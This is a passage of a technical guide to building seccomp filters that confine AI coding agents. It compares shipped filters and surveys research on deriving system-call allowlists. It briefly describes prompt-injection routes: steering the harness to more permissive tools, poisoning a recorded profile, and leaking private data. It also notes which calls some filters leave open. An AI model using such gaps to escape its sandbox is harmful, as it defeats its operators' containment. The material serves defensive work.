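According to comments in its code, ai-jail uses a denylist because agents run arbitrary compilers, language runtimes and tools, and nobody can predict which system calls these will need. Rustbox's *Seccomp Filtering*, which documents a sandbox for running code in several languages, makes a similar case, noting that the Java virtual machine's system calls change even between minor versions.

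Rustbox also claims that Python makes more than 100 different system calls during `import sys`, but gives no system-call trace to support this. The claim is implausible because `sys` is built into the interpreter and already loaded when a script imports it. The figure may be the total number of calls at start-up rather than the number of different ones. The general argument doesn't depend on this figure, since Python packages can contain compiled code and start any other program.

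A profile that is too strict can also reduce security. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, when the sandbox makes a command fail, the coding agent Claude Code may retry it outside the sandbox with the user's approval. Administrators can disable these retries. Where they have not, a profile that breaks ordinary commands will lead users to approve retries, which run without any filter. Whether to refuse a rarely used call therefore depends on how much kernel code that puts out of reach and how many commands may leave the sandbox as a result.

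These are good reasons for a generous profile, but they do not require a denylist. An author can put every widely used call on an allowlist and return an error for the rest, which lets many programs keep running. The remaining objection is that someone has to extend the list as libraries change, and a small project may not have anyone to do that.

#### Designs between the two

Docker's default profile is an allowlist, but it permits so many system calls that users experience it much like a denylist. Docker's documentation explains the profile mainly by listing the calls it blocks, and advises users not to change it. Most existing software runs under the profile, and new system calls stay blocked until a developer adds them to the list.

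A denylist of calls can also contain an allowlist of arguments, as in Zerobox, a sandbox derived from OpenAI's Codex. A rule in its code permits only local sockets, so it also refuses any address family that Linux may add later. NVIDIA instead lists three families that OpenShell blocks, which are used for raw network packets, Bluetooth and communication between virtual machines. NVIDIA does not list `AF_ALG`, the family behind Docker's recent rule, as either blocked or permitted, so an administrator should test whether OpenShell blocks it.

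A third option is to add a limit on system-call numbers to a denylist. The filter permits unlisted calls up to the highest number its author has reviewed and returns "not implemented" for anything above it, much as runc does for calls newer than its profile. This single comparison fixes the worst weakness of a denylist, because a kernel upgrade no longer adds unreviewed calls. Programs behave as they would on an older kernel, and the author can raise the limit after reviewing the new calls. The filter still permits older calls that the author forgot to block, but it suits a project that cannot maintain a full allowlist.

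### One filter for all tools or one for each

An agent's minimal profile is longer than a single program's when its tools share one filter, because the filter must let every tool make the calls that any of them needs. Suppose a search tool needs 40 different calls, a compiler needs 55 and a package manager needs 70. If 35 calls are common to all three, for starting up, managing memory and reading files, and the others do not overlap, the tools have 5, 20 and 35 calls of their own. The shared filter then has to permit 35 + 5 + 20 + 35 = 95 calls, so the search tool can make 55 calls it never uses, including the package manager's network calls.

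With a separate filter for each tool, the search tool would be limited to its 40 calls and no process would have more than 70. This helps if a malicious file exploits a bug in the search tool to take control of it. It helps less if an attacker controls the model through prompt injection, because they can ask the harness to run the package manager, which has the most permissive filter. All 95 calls remain available across the three tools, although no single process can use them all.

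The shell's filter is harder to keep minimal because every program that `make test` starts inherits it. The filter must therefore permit everything the compiler, the Python interpreter and the package manager need. A wrapper could add a narrower filter just before the compiler starts, but hostile code in the shell could call the compiler directly.

The large agent products apply one boundary to everything the shell starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists git, package managers and test runners among the programs that inherit the same restrictions in Codex, and Anthropic does the same for every shell command and its child processes. Separate filters are more practical for tools that the harness starts itself and that always run the same program, such as file search, so a workable arrangement is one general filter for the shell and a narrower one for each of these tools.

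Another compromise is to offer a few levels instead of a filter for every program. sandbox-rs has six, which permit 42, 116, 149, 163, 181 and 202 named calls. Each level includes every call from the level below, so a program can get calls it doesn't need. The fifth level adds 18 network calls for programs that need sockets, but those programs also get the fourth level's 14 scheduling and memory-placement calls. Adding the network calls directly to the third level would permit 167 calls instead of 181. Independent groups of calls that an operator can combine come closer to the minimum than nested levels.

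### The filters that products ship

Docker's default profile is the most widely applicable of the filters compared here, but its size is hard to state. According to the documentation, it disables "around 44" of more than 300 calls, but the documentation's table of significant blocked calls has 55 entries. The table includes `clone`, `personality` and `socket`, which the profile refuses only with certain arguments, and `ptrace`, which it blocks only on kernels before 4.8. About ten other entries concern calls that the documentation describes as obsolete or long unused. The documentation gives no exact count of permitted calls.

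OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex on Linux uses bubblewrap and seccomp by default. The filter code in Zerobox, which still carries Codex's error types and its two network modes, allows calls by default. With the network off, it blocks 19 calls outright. Six are `ptrace`, the two calls for reading and writing another process's memory, and the three io_uring calls. The other 13 concern sockets, including `bind`, `listen` and `accept4`, so a test that starts its own web server fails in this mode. In proxy mode, the filter blocks only the first six outright and limits which sockets a process can create.

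If the user opens the network fully without a managed proxy, Zerobox installs no seccomp filter. This also removes the rules on `ptrace` and io_uring, which are useful whether or not the process has network access. The filter is mainly a network control. It does not block `bpf`, `userfaultfd`, `keyctl` or `unshare` in any mode, and Zerobox relies on bubblewrap and the kernel's permission checks for restrictions the filter does not cover.

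Anthropic's filter has an even narrower purpose. Anthropic describes it as an optional part of Claude Code's sandbox that blocks local (Unix domain) sockets. Bubblewrap restricts files, and a proxy outside the sandbox controls network access. As documented, the filter does not block a broad set of kernel calls, although the word "seccomp" might suggest that it does.

OpenShell applies two filters. The supervisor installs the first on itself after its privileged setup. This filter blocks mounting, kernel modules and kernel replacement, among other things, but allows `setns` because the supervisor needs it to enter the sandbox's network namespace. The child process inherits this filter and later receives a second, which refuses 21 calls outright, including `setns`. NVIDIA lists four more that it blocks depending on their arguments. One of the 21 is `memfd_create`, which makes a file that exists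 only in memory. Graphics and GPU software also uses this call, so a denylist can also break legitimate programs.

OpenShell's technical documentation lists blocked calls and labels the first filter a "denylist", so it is a better guide than a marketing page by NVIDIA (2026), which describes the filter as an allowlist.

ai-jail refuses 43 calls on x86-64 and 48 in its stricter "lockdown" mode. Three of the five extra calls control where a program's memory is placed, and the normal mode permits them because the Java and Go runtimes may use them. All refusals return "not permitted". Rustbox claims 51 refused calls, though its table names 42, and varies the answer: "not implemented" for io_uring, "not permitted" for calls that crash handlers try, and immediate death for `mount`, `bpf` and similar calls. It does this by stacking several filters.

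Scarab, a runtime that starts each agent as its own process, derives an allowlist from the agent's trust level and declared permissions. Scarab calls these permissions "capabilities", but they are separate from Linux capabilities. An agent at the lowest level gets little more than `read`, `write`, memory allocation and exit, while higher levels add file and network calls. An agent that declares permission to run commands also gets `clone` and `execve`, plus `unshare`, which the runtime uses for sandboxed children. This design comes closest to the definition of a minimal profile, provided the declarations are accurate. For an agent with a shell, though, one declaration covers every program it might start. Permission to run commands is also the most useful one for a coding agent, and it allows the agent to create user namespaces through `unshare`.

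| Filter | Calls not on its list | Calls it refuses outright | Result of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker default | Refused | All unlisted calls; 55 documented entries, some partial | Error |
| Codex filter in Zerobox, network off | Permitted | 19 | Error |
| Codex filter in Zerobox, proxy mode | Permitted | 6 | Error |
| Anthropic, optional filter | Documentation covers only local sockets | None documented; blocks local sockets | Not documented |
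| NVIDIA OpenShell, second filter | Permitted | 21 | Error for argument rules; otherwise not documented |
| ai-jail on x86-64 | Permitted | 43, or 48 in lockdown | Error |
| Rustbox | Permitted | 42 named, 51 claimed | Error or death, by call |
| Scarab | Refused | All calls outside the agent's list | Death |

Codex's own sandbox may fail inside a container because it uses Bubblewrap, which needs to create namespaces, and Docker's default profile blocks the calls for that. OpenAI advises users in this situation to configure the container for the isolation they need and run Codex with its sandbox off. The container's profile is then the only seccomp filter on the agent's commands, and it also applies to the harness, so a custom profile must add the harness's own calls to the union.

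## Deriving the list of calls

A profile author can find a workload's system calls by recording them while it runs or by analysing its code without running it. Recording tends to miss some calls, because no run exercises everything a program can do, while code analysis tends to list too many, because it has to include every call the program might make. *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers* (Wan, Lo and colleagues, 2017) describes the results as a lower and an upper bound on a program's behaviour. Researchers developed both methods for programs that rarely change, such as web servers, but an agent may write a program and run it a few seconds later.

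### Recording a workload

The simplest recorder is `strace`, which attaches to a process through the debugging interface `ptrace` and prints each call with its arguments and result. With the option `-f` it follows child processes, which matters for `make test` because the compiler and the tests run as child processes. The kernel has to stop the process and wake the recorder at every call, so the program runs slowly. In *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications*, Canella, Werner and colleagues (2020) built a similar tracer and found that the short call `getppid` took 17,103 processor cycles under it instead of 1,358. Delays like this can make a test time out, and the recording then doesn't show the program's normal behaviour.

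A log-only filter returns the verdict `LOG` for every call, which records the calls without a debugger. Like any seccomp filter, it covers the whole process tree. The Linux kernel documentation recommends this verdict to developers who want to learn which calls an application needs without many rounds of trial and error. The kernel setting `actions_logged` must include the word `log`, or the recording will be empty.

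The kernel's audit system can also record calls under its own rules, for example every call by one user account. An eBPF recorder is a small program that runs inside the kernel where system calls enter and adds each call number to a table. It adds little overhead, but loading it takes privileges that a tool process should not have, so it must be started outside the sandbox. Any of these recorders can lose events on a busy machine, and a simple check is to record the same workload twice and compare the lists.

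The recording should start where the harness will later install the real filter. Wan and colleagues traced Docker's `hello-world` container, which prints one message and exits, and found 24 different system calls. Docker's own start-up code made 22 of them, and the program needed only `write` and `exit`.

### The Kubernetes procedure

Kubernetes is software for running containers on many machines. Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp* demonstrates a log-only recording with `http-echo`, a small web server that returns a fixed text:

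1. The administrator starts the container under a profile that contains nothing but the default verdict `LOG`.
2. A request from the command-line program `curl` makes the server do its normal work.
3. The administrator reads the call numbers from the system log. The sample lines contain 51, 54, 202, 288, 0 and 270, which on x86-64 are `getsockname`, `setsockopt`, `futex`, `accept4`, `read` and `pselect6`.
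4. A new profile permits a list of named calls and returns an error for all others. The example has 54 names.
5. The administrator restarts the container under this profile, repeats the request and looks for new lines in the log.

According to the Kubernetes documentation, the log is unlikely to contain every call the program uses. The empty log expected in the last step is also weak evidence that the list is complete, because the kernel logs a call refused with an error code only if the program that installed the filter enabled that logging. Wan and colleagues avoided this problem by setting their filters to kill on a violation during testing, which produces a log entry, and to return an error only in production.

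Each log line names the program that made the call, so an author can split one recording of an agent session into separate lists for the shell, the compiler and the package manager. The lines do not contain the call's arguments, so a rule such as "local sockets only" requires a second recording with `strace` or a similar tool.

The Security Profiles Operator, an add-on from the Kubernetes project, automates the procedure. The administrator creates a recording object that selects containers by label and takes its data from either the audit log or an eBPF program. When a selected container ends, the operator saves the recorded calls as a profile, and it can merge the profiles of several copies of a container into their union. Merging suits a team that runs many agent sandboxes, since each session adds a different workload.

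However, recording adds every call the process makes to the list of permitted calls. Wan and colleagues note that if a container is malicious from the start, its malicious calls end up on the list. The same would happen if an agent followed planted instructions during a recorded session. It is safer to record the agent on tasks and repositories that the operator trusts, and to read the list before enforcing it.

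### What a recording misses

Failures are the most important gap in a recording for a coding agent, because its commands often fail. When a C program detects that its memory is corrupt, it typically calls the library function `abort`, which sends a signal through `tgkill`. A recording of successful builds may not contain that call. If the filter refuses it, the program exits in an unusual way and the model gets a misleading error message. Recorded workloads should therefore include failed compilations, crashing tests, timeouts, a full disk and a missing network.

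Rare inputs have a similar effect. `tar` does not need `symlinkat` to extract an archive of ordinary files, but it will if a later archive contains a symbolic link. The calls also depend on hardware. To place its data, a language runtime may call `mbind` only on machines with several separate banks of memory, which a developer's laptop does not have.

A recording can miss calls that a process usually handles without entering the kernel. For example, `clock_gettime` usually does not appear because the process reads the clock through a shortcut called the vDSO. On a machine whose clock hardware doesn't support this shortcut, the same program makes a real system call, and a filter built from the recording refuses it. The kernel documentation suggests testing on x86 with the clock source switched to one such as `acpi_pm`, which forces the real call. For an agent profile, it is simpler to permit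 the clock-reading calls, because they give an attacker almost nothing.

*BEACON* (Kang, Marin and colleagues, 2025) tries to find such hidden behaviour systematically. The tool runs a container in simulated environments, which it selects with heuristics because there are too many combinations to test them all. It also scores calls by their security risk and their value to the program, so an operator can adjust how strict the policy is. The evaluation covered 45 known vulnerabilities, and in two demonstrations the resulting policies blocked working exploits. Varying the environment would also help with an agent's fixed tools, but it can't reveal the calls of a script that hasn't been written yet.

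### How many recordings are enough

If a fraction p of runs need a certain call and the runs are independent, the probability that n recorded runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a call that 1% of runs need, the probability that 100 recorded runs all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

| Share of runs that need the call | Chance that 100 recordings miss it | Recordings needed to cut that chance to 5% |
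|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

The number in the last column is roughly 3 divided by p. It applies to a single rare call, and a workload may have several. If ten calls each occur independently in 1% of runs, 299 recordings still leave a 40% chance of missing at least one. Cutting that chance to 5% takes 525 recordings.

A call missing from the list soon affects an agent, even if few commands need it. If 1% of commands need the call, a session of 200 commands has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of including at least one that does.

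If one test suite is run 300 times, the runs are not independent, because each takes nearly the same path through the code. This weakens the most encouraging result in Wan and colleagues' study, which recorded the system calls of eight popular containers: the web servers Nginx, Apache and Node.js, four databases, and Python with the web framework Django. The lists stopped growing within two minutes and ended with between 66 and 105 calls, but this shows only that the chosen tests had stopped triggering new calls.

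They then enforced the lists and ran 30 typical uses, such as fetching a page or inserting a record, without a refusal. Even if those uses had been a random sample of real use, zero failures in 30 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly one in ten. The uses were simple operations chosen from the documentation, so the rate for unusual uses could be higher.

A profile author can estimate how many new calls the next run will add by keeping the recordings separate, counting the calls that appear in exactly one of them, and dividing by the number of recordings. If 100 recordings contain four such calls, the next run will add about 0.04 new calls on average. This is the Good–Turing estimate. It works only if the next run resembles the earlier ones, so the recordings should come from different projects and tasks rather than from repeated runs on one project.

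### Finding the calls in the code

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it, so it can find calls on paths that no test reaches. DeMarinis, Williams-King and colleagues, in *sysfilter*, describe a tool from 2020 that works on compiled programs:

1. The tool starts with the program file and adds the shared libraries that it names, then the libraries that those name. The author has to supply any plug-ins that the program chooses while running.
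2. It finds every function in this code that contains the processor instruction `syscall`.
3. It works backwards from each instruction to find the number in the register that selects the call. Usually the compiler has put a constant there just before, such as 3 for `close`. The C library also has a general function, `syscall()`, that takes the number as an argument, so there the tool examines the callers instead.
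4. It builds a call graph, which shows which functions can call which others. The graph begins with the program's entry point and its start-up and exit code, and continues into the libraries.
5. The list is the union of all call numbers in the functions that the graph reaches.

The call graph is essential because the C library contains code for almost every system call. Without the call graph, the list for nearly every program would include nearly every call.

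The list also grows too long in step 4. In a direct call, the instruction contains the address of the function. In an indirect call, the program takes the address from a variable, and the tool often can't determine which values that variable may have. Suppose a program reads a file with `openat`, `read` and `close`, then calls an output function through a variable. It contains three output functions, for the screen (`write`), for email (`socket`, `connect`, `sendto`) and for a printer (`ioctl`, `write`). In practice the variable always points to the screen function, so the program needs only four system calls. A tool that can't rule out the other two functions includes all three and lists eight system calls.

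Tools shorten the list in several ways. *sysfilter* removes a function if the program takes its address only in unreachable code. The compiler-based tool of Canella and colleagues includes only functions whose argument and result types match the indirect call. Type matching wouldn't help in the example if all three output functions had the same types, and the C library's `read` and `write` functions pose this problem. Points-to analysis, which tracks the possible values of each variable, can be more precise but takes much longer on large programs.

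Step 3 does not work for some programs. DeMarinis and colleagues could not produce lists for the virtual-machine program QEMU or the stress-testing tool stress-ng, because both contain code that can make a system call with any number.

### What the tools achieved

DeMarinis and colleagues analysed about 30,000 programs from the Debian distribution on a kernel with 347 system calls. The median program's list had 90 calls, and the longest list had 215. Even the list for `/bin/false`, which only reports failure, had 40, mostly for loading libraries. The team enforced the lists on 411 programs and ran about 38,500 tests without any breakage. However, they left out tests that started arbitrary external programs, such as shell and Perl scripts, which an agent's shell does constantly.

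They also checked 23 known kernel vulnerabilities against the Debian lists. The share of programs that could still make the calls needed to exploit a given vulnerability ranged from 0.09% to 64%. A bug in `bpf` was near the bottom at 0.12%, and one that involved `clone` and `unshare` was at the top. Static filters therefore protected many more programs against bugs in rarely used calls than against bugs in common ones.

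Containers are harder to profile because an image often holds most of a Linux distribution, and the tool has to identify which of those programs matter. *Confine* (Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, 2020) combined a short recording with static analysis. The tool runs the container for 60 seconds by default, records each program that starts, and then analyses those programs and their libraries (Stony Brook University, *About Confine*). Across 150 Docker images, it disabled at least 145 of 326 calls for more than half of the containers, which blocked 51 known kernel vulnerabilities. The method relies on a container starting all its programs early, but an agent may not start its compiler or package manager until an hour into a session.

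Canella and colleagues' system, Chestnut, has a compiler-based tool for source code, a second tool for compiled programs, and a tracer that adds missed calls or removes unused ones. They tested it on 18 programs and compared the calls it found with those the programs made in their tests:

| Program | Found from source | Used in tests | Found in compiled program | Used in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
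| `ls` | 24 | 14 | 39 | 18 |
| `git` | 82 | 42 | 85 | 42 |
| FFmpeg (video conversion) | 63 | 27 | 91 | 27 |
| Nginx (web server) | 105 | 48 | 106 | 51 |
| SQLite (database) | 92 | 72 | 102 | 72 |

Part of each list went unused, sometimes half or more. Some of the unused calls may still be necessary, because the tests did not run all the code. For FFmpeg, they covered 59% of the lines.

Chestnut also missed calls. The tracer had to add 13 calls for the compiled version of SQLite, and the source-based tool overlooked `clone` in one C library because that library implements it in assembly language. The commands `git diff` and `git log` broke because they start a separate program to display their output, which needed calls that the inherited filter blocked. This failure matters most for an agent because its shell starts one program after another. An Nginx server ran under a Chestnut filter for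 six months and handled about 100,000 requests without a violation.

On average, the tools blocked more than 60% of 175 known kernel vulnerabilities. Canella and colleagues counted a vulnerability as blocked if the filter refused at least one call that the exploit needs. The figure was above 80% for the ten small utilities among the 18 programs, such as `ls` and `pwd`, but only 36% to 38% for the eight larger programs. The lower figure is probably a better guide to what a filter for compilers and package managers could achieve.

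They also found a serious fault when they ran *sysfilter* on statically linked programs, which contain their own copies of the libraries. In its default mode it found only 12 calls for the database Redis, because its shortening step had removed the program's main function. With that step switched off, it found 74. DeMarinis and colleagues had specified a different input file format, so the test may not have been entirely fair. But it shows why anyone who derives a list should run the program under it before relying on it.

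Later tools produce shorter lists. *B-Side* (2024) found an average of 43 calls per program across 557 Debian programs, where two other tools found 271 and 95. On a smaller set of popular applications, it scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and superfluous calls, while the other tools scored 0.31 and 0.53. The length of a derived list therefore depends heavily on the tool used.

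Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*, accept that the static list is too long and add a check while the program runs. They tested 100 programs, 80 common utilities and 20 from popular container images. Static analysis permitted 87 of 335 calls on average, but only 14 of these appeared in recordings of 100 runs per program. Of the 87, 39 were on the list at least partly because of indirect calls, and no program made any of those 39 during testing.

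A kernel module examines the doubtful calls. It reads the program's stack, which holds the chain of function calls in progress, and refuses the system call if the chain doesn't match any path the static analysis found. All 100 programs ran correctly, with about 1% overhead. The seccomp filters blocked 87 known vulnerabilities, including 50 that they blocked for every program. Checking the calls that arose from indirect calls blocked up to eight more.

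The module stops checking a call after approving it once, so an attacker who takes over the program later can use that call freely. The design also needs a specially compiled C library and a module that changes the kernel's call table, which many operators would consider a risk.

| Study | Method | Programs | Size of the lists | Known kernel vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Recording | 8 containers | 66 to 105 calls | No count |
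| DeMarinis and colleagues | Static, compiled code | About 30,000 | Median 90 of 347 | 23 checked; 0.09% to 64% of programs could still reach each |
| Ghavamnia and colleagues | 60-second recording, then static | 150 images | At most 181 of 326 for over half | 51 blocked |
| Canella and colleagues | Static, with optional tracing | 18 | 3 to 106 of 349 | Over 60% of 175 on average |
| Zhan and colleagues | Static, with run-time checks | 100 | Average 87 of 335 | 87 blocked in total, plus up to 8 |

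The vulnerability counts don't show which method is best, because each team chose its own bugs and its own programs.

### Dropping calls after start-up

A server can block the system calls it needs only at start-up by installing a second, stricter filter before it begins answering requests. For Nginx, as described earlier, this removes 16 of 109 calls.

Static analysis can find the second list by starting the call graph at the function that handles requests instead of at the program's entry point. Temporal specialization, a 2020 system from the Confine team, did this for servers. According to Canella and colleagues, it relied on points-to analysis, which raised the time to compile Nginx from one minute to 83 minutes. Their own source-based tool added about eight seconds but did not separate start-up from serving. *SysPart* derives phase-based filters from compiled programs, and *B-Side* also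 detects phases. The most recent of these systems is *SysComb* (2026), described earlier.

These savings mostly disappear in an agent's process tree. `make test` keeps starting new programs until it finishes, and each one has to load its libraries, so start-up calls are needed throughout. The harness has a serving phase, but every tool process it started would inherit a stricter filter placed on the harness. Phases are more useful for a tool that starts once and then answers many requests, such as a code-search server.

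A simpler version of the idea removes `execve` from the list of allowed calls for a program that never starts others. A filter installed by the harness cannot do this, because it must allow the `execve` call that starts the program. *sysfilter* instead attaches a small library to the program, which installs the filter after `execve` has finished. This method suits only trusted tools, since an attacker's program could leave the library out.

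### Programs the agent has not written yet

None of these methods gives a tight list for Python itself. A Python script is data that the interpreter reads, so static analysis of the interpreter finds the interpreter's system calls rather than the script's. Python keeps the addresses of its built-in functions in tables, so a conservative analysis includes all of them. Since version 3.12, these functions have included one for `unshare`, so the derived list would let every script create user namespaces, even if no script in the project does. Python's `ctypes` module can also call any function in the C library, including `syscall()`, which can make a system call with any number.

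Recording has the opposite problem, because running a script reveals only the calls that script makes. Wan and colleagues thought recording the plain Python container would be useless, since Python programs can potentially make any call, so they installed Django to give the container a specific task. A coding agent's sandbox is much closer to the plain container. DeMarinis and colleagues likewise say that *sysfilter* is not meant for command interpreters or language runtimes. It could work out which program an `execve` call would start in only about 30% of cases.

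Analysing a C program after the agent has written it and before it runs would still not protect the machine. DeMarinis et al. and Canella et al. assume a harmless program that an attacker takes over through a bug. If the new program is hostile, it contains the calls its attack needs, and the analysis would put them on the allowed list. The stack check of Zhan et al. has the same weakness, because a hostile program can arrange its own stack to look like an approved path.

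The list for an agent's shell therefore has to come from workloads that the operator has accepted in advance, and new programs are limited to the calls on that list. The methods still work well for the parts that stay the same: the shell, `make`, the compiler, `git`, the package manager and any fixed search tool. *sysfilter* has a mode that combines the lists of programs that start one another and applies the result to all of them. A profile's author can also combine the lists by hand and add the calls recorded while running typical Python and Node.js projects.

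Using both methods on the same program also shows which calls need a person's judgment. The tests used 42 of the 85 calls that Chestnut found in the compiled version of `git`. Those 42 belong on the list. The other 43 may be rare but necessary, or may come from indirect calls that never happen. Whoever writes the profile can permit those of the 43 that reach little kernel code and refuse the dangerous ones until a real command fails without them.

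## A worked profile, and how to add a call to it

This example profile is for a tool process that runs a single Python script on a folder of files, for instance when a user asks an agent to add up the figures in some spreadsheets. The script is allowed to read the files, write a result and use threads, but not to access the network or start other programs, so its profile can be much shorter than one for a shell.

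### The list of calls

evalbox's *seccomp.rs*, the filter code of a sandbox library written in Rust, contains a published allowlist to start from. It permits 172 calls with any arguments and three more, `clone`, `socket` and `ioctl`, with argument rules. evalbox also has to support network access and child processes, so the spreadsheet script can do without most of the list.

The table below keeps 48 of the 175 calls. An asterisk marks a call with an argument rule. The selection is illustrative and based on how Python and glibc normally work rather than on a published recording, so an operator should check it against recordings of real scripts. For example, a script that imports the numerical library NumPy may also need `sched_getaffinity`.

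| Group | Calls | What Python uses them for |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | `brk`, `mmap`, `munmap`, `mprotect`, `mremap`, `madvise` | Loading shared libraries and storing the script's data |
| Files | `openat`, `close`, `read`, `pread64`, `write`, `lseek`, `fstat`, `newfstatat`, `access`, `readlink`, `getdents64`, `getcwd`, `fcntl`, `ftruncate`, `mkdir`, `rename`, `unlink`, `ioctl`* | Finding modules, reading the input and writing results |
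| Time | `clock_gettime`, `clock_nanosleep` | Sleeping, and reading the clock on machines without the vDSO shortcut |
| Threads | `clone`*, `futex`, `set_tid_address`, `set_robust_list`, `rseq`, `gettid`, `arch_prctl`, `prctl`* | Starting threads and making them wait for each other. glibc makes some of these calls even in a program with one thread |
| Signals and exit | `rt_sigaction`, `rt_sigprocmask`, `rt_sigreturn`, `sigaltstack`, `tgkill`*, `exit`, `exit_group` | Handling interruptions, aborting after a crash, and ending |
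| Start-up values | `getrandom`, `getpid`, `getuid`, `geteuid`, `getgid`, `getegid`, `prlimit64`* | Seeding hash tables, and finding the user's identity and the stack size |

The filter cannot read paths, so the file calls it allows work on any path, and Landlock has to restrict the script to its folder. Before starting the script, the harness should also close every file and socket the script doesn't need, so that the script cannot inherit them.

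### Argument rules and the default verdict

| Call | Permitted only if | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `clone` | The flags AND `0x7E030000` give `0x00010000` | New threads, but no child processes or namespaces |
| `ioctl` | The command is `TCGETS` or `FIOCLEX` | Python can test whether a file is a terminal and mark a file to close when a new program starts |
| `prctl` | The first argument is 15 (`PR_SET_NAME`) | Python can name a thread but cannot change other process settings |
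| `prlimit64` | The third argument is null | The script can read resource limits but not change them |
| `tgkill` | The signal is 6 (`SIGABRT`) | A crashing program can abort |

The mask for `clone` contains the seven namespace bits described earlier and the bit that makes the new task a thread instead of a process. When glibc starts a thread, it passes the flags `0x3D0F00`. ANDing these with the mask gives `0x10000`, which is the thread bit, so the filter permits the call. When glibc creates a child process, it passes `0x1200011`. ANDing that with the mask gives zero, so the filter refuses the call.

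The rule for `prlimit64` checks the value of the third argument, a pointer, without dereferencing it. This argument normally points to a new limit, but if it is null, the call only reads the current limit.

evalbox is more permissive with all five calls. It lets `clone` create child processes, and it permits every `ioctl` command except three risky ones for terminals. It permits `prctl`, `prlimit64` and `tgkill` with any arguments, and relies on Landlock to keep signals inside the sandbox. Its comments attribute this protection to version 5 of Landlock's interface, but *Sandlock* gives version 6, which needs Linux 6.12 or later. Anyone who copies the list should check what their kernel supports.

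Unlisted calls get EPERM, which Python usually turns into an exception that the model can read. evalbox kills the process instead. The example profile kills only for calls from another architecture, and returns ENOSYS for call numbers above the highest one its author has reviewed. In the JSON format that Docker reads, part of the profile looks like this:

```json
{
  "defaultAction": "SCMP_ACT_ERRNO",
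  "defaultErrnoRet": 1,
  "architectures": ["SCMP_ARCH_X86_64"],
  "syscalls": [
    { "names": ["brk", "mmap", "munmap", "mprotect", "mremap", "madvise"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW" },
    { "names": ["clone"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW",
      "args": [{ "index": 0, "value": 2114125824, "valueTwo": 65536,
                 "op": "SCMP_CMP_MASKED_EQ" }] },
    { "names": ["clone3"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ERRNO", "errnoRet": 38 },
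    { "names": ["prlimit64"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW",
      "args": [{ "index": 2, "value": 0, "op": "SCMP_CMP_EQ" }] }
  ]
}
```

The two large numbers under `clone` are the mask and the required result in decimal. Error 38 is ENOSYS.

### Letting execve work once

The list does not contain `execve`, but the harness needs that call once, to start Python, and a single filter cannot count calls. A small trusted launcher, written in Python with one compiled module, can solve this with two filters:

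1. The harness creates a child process, which sets no_new_privs and applies the Landlock rules. It then installs an outer filter that permits the 48 calls plus `execve` and `seccomp`.
2. The child calls `execve` to start Python with the launcher.
3. The launcher installs an inner filter that refuses `execve` and `seccomp` and permits everything else.
4. The launcher reads the agent's script and runs it in the same interpreter.

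Both filters apply from step 3 onwards, and a refusal outranks a permission, so the script can make only the 48 calls.

None of the agent's code should run before step 3. The harness can start Python with the options `-I` and `-S`, which make it ignore environment variables and skip any start-up files in installed packages. A mistake here would do little harm, because code that ran early would gain only `execve` and `seccomp`. With `execve`, the script could replace itself with another program, but that program would inherit the outer filter and the Landlock rules. An operator who can't use a launcher can therefore leave `execve` on the list with only a modest loss of protection.

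### A script that needs a subprocess

Suppose some of the files are PDFs, and the agent writes a script that runs the converter `pdftotext` through Python's `subprocess` module. Python stops with "Operation not permitted". If the harness has switched on logging for refused calls, the kernel log contains a line like this illustrative one, with some fields left out:

```
type=SECCOMP comm="python3" sig=0 arch=c000003e syscall=293 code=0x50000
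```

Number 293 is `pipe2`, and the code stands for `ERRNO`. The `subprocess` module opens a pipe before it creates the child, so that the child can report a failed start. If the operator added only `pipe2`, the script would stop at the next missing call. It is quicker to run the script once on a harmless PDF in a test sandbox, with the default verdict set to `LOG` and without the inner filter. The log then shows most of the calls that need a decision. It leaves out `execve`, which the outer filter already permits, and the `clone` call for a child process, which Python makes only if `vfork` fails. A second run with `vfork` refused brings that `clone` call into the log. The table covers the calls that Python makes in the first run, plus these two:

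| Call | What happens without it | Kernel code it opens | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pipe2` | `subprocess` fails | Pipes | Permit |
| `vfork` | Python tries `fork`, which calls `clone` | Process creation | Leave out |
| `clone` for a process | `subprocess` fails | Mostly the code that also starts threads | Permit without namespace flags |
| `dup2` | The child cannot redirect its output | The table of open files | Permit |
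| `close_range` | Python closes files one at a time | The table of open files | Leave out |
| `execve` | The converter cannot start | Program loading, and every program the script can reach | Permit, with Landlock limiting the programs |
| `wait4` | Python cannot read the exit status | Process bookkeeping | Permit |
| `poll` | Python cannot wait for two outputs at once | Waiting for files and pipes | Permit |

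The operator can usefully narrow only one of these calls, `clone`, by argument. Its rule again requires the flags masked with `0x7E020000` to equal zero, which permits threads and processes but no new namespaces. The converter also inherits the filter, so the operator needs to examine any calls it makes that aren't on the list in the same way.

A refused call in the log doesn't prove that a command failed. If a script copies a file with `shutil.copyfile`, the log may show a refused `sendfile`, but the copy still succeeds because Python falls back to `read` and `write`, so the profile doesn't need `sendfile` for this copy. In other cases, the agent could rewrite the script to avoid the refused call. For example, it could extract text from many PDFs with a Python library that doesn't start a child process.

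For each permitted call, the operator should record the rule, the command that failed without it, the kernel and C library versions, and who approved it. Without this record, operators will be reluctant to remove the call when the converter is no longer in use.

The new tests should include a damaged PDF and a conversion that takes too long. They should also check that creating a namespace and opening a socket still fail. Commands that worked before need to be rerun, because a program that used a fallback may switch to the newly allowed call, and that code path may need another call that the profile blocks.

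### A script that needs a download

The agent next writes a script that fetches exchange rates from a website. The log shows that the filter refused system call 41, `socket`. The model may receive only a name lookup error, because the lookup is the first step that needs a socket, and it may then treat the website's address as wrong.

The harness can often download the file itself and put it in the script's folder, so the script needs no new calls. This is also safer, because a process that has private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out can leak the private data if someone plants instructions in the content. *Sandlock* takes this point from Simon Willison.

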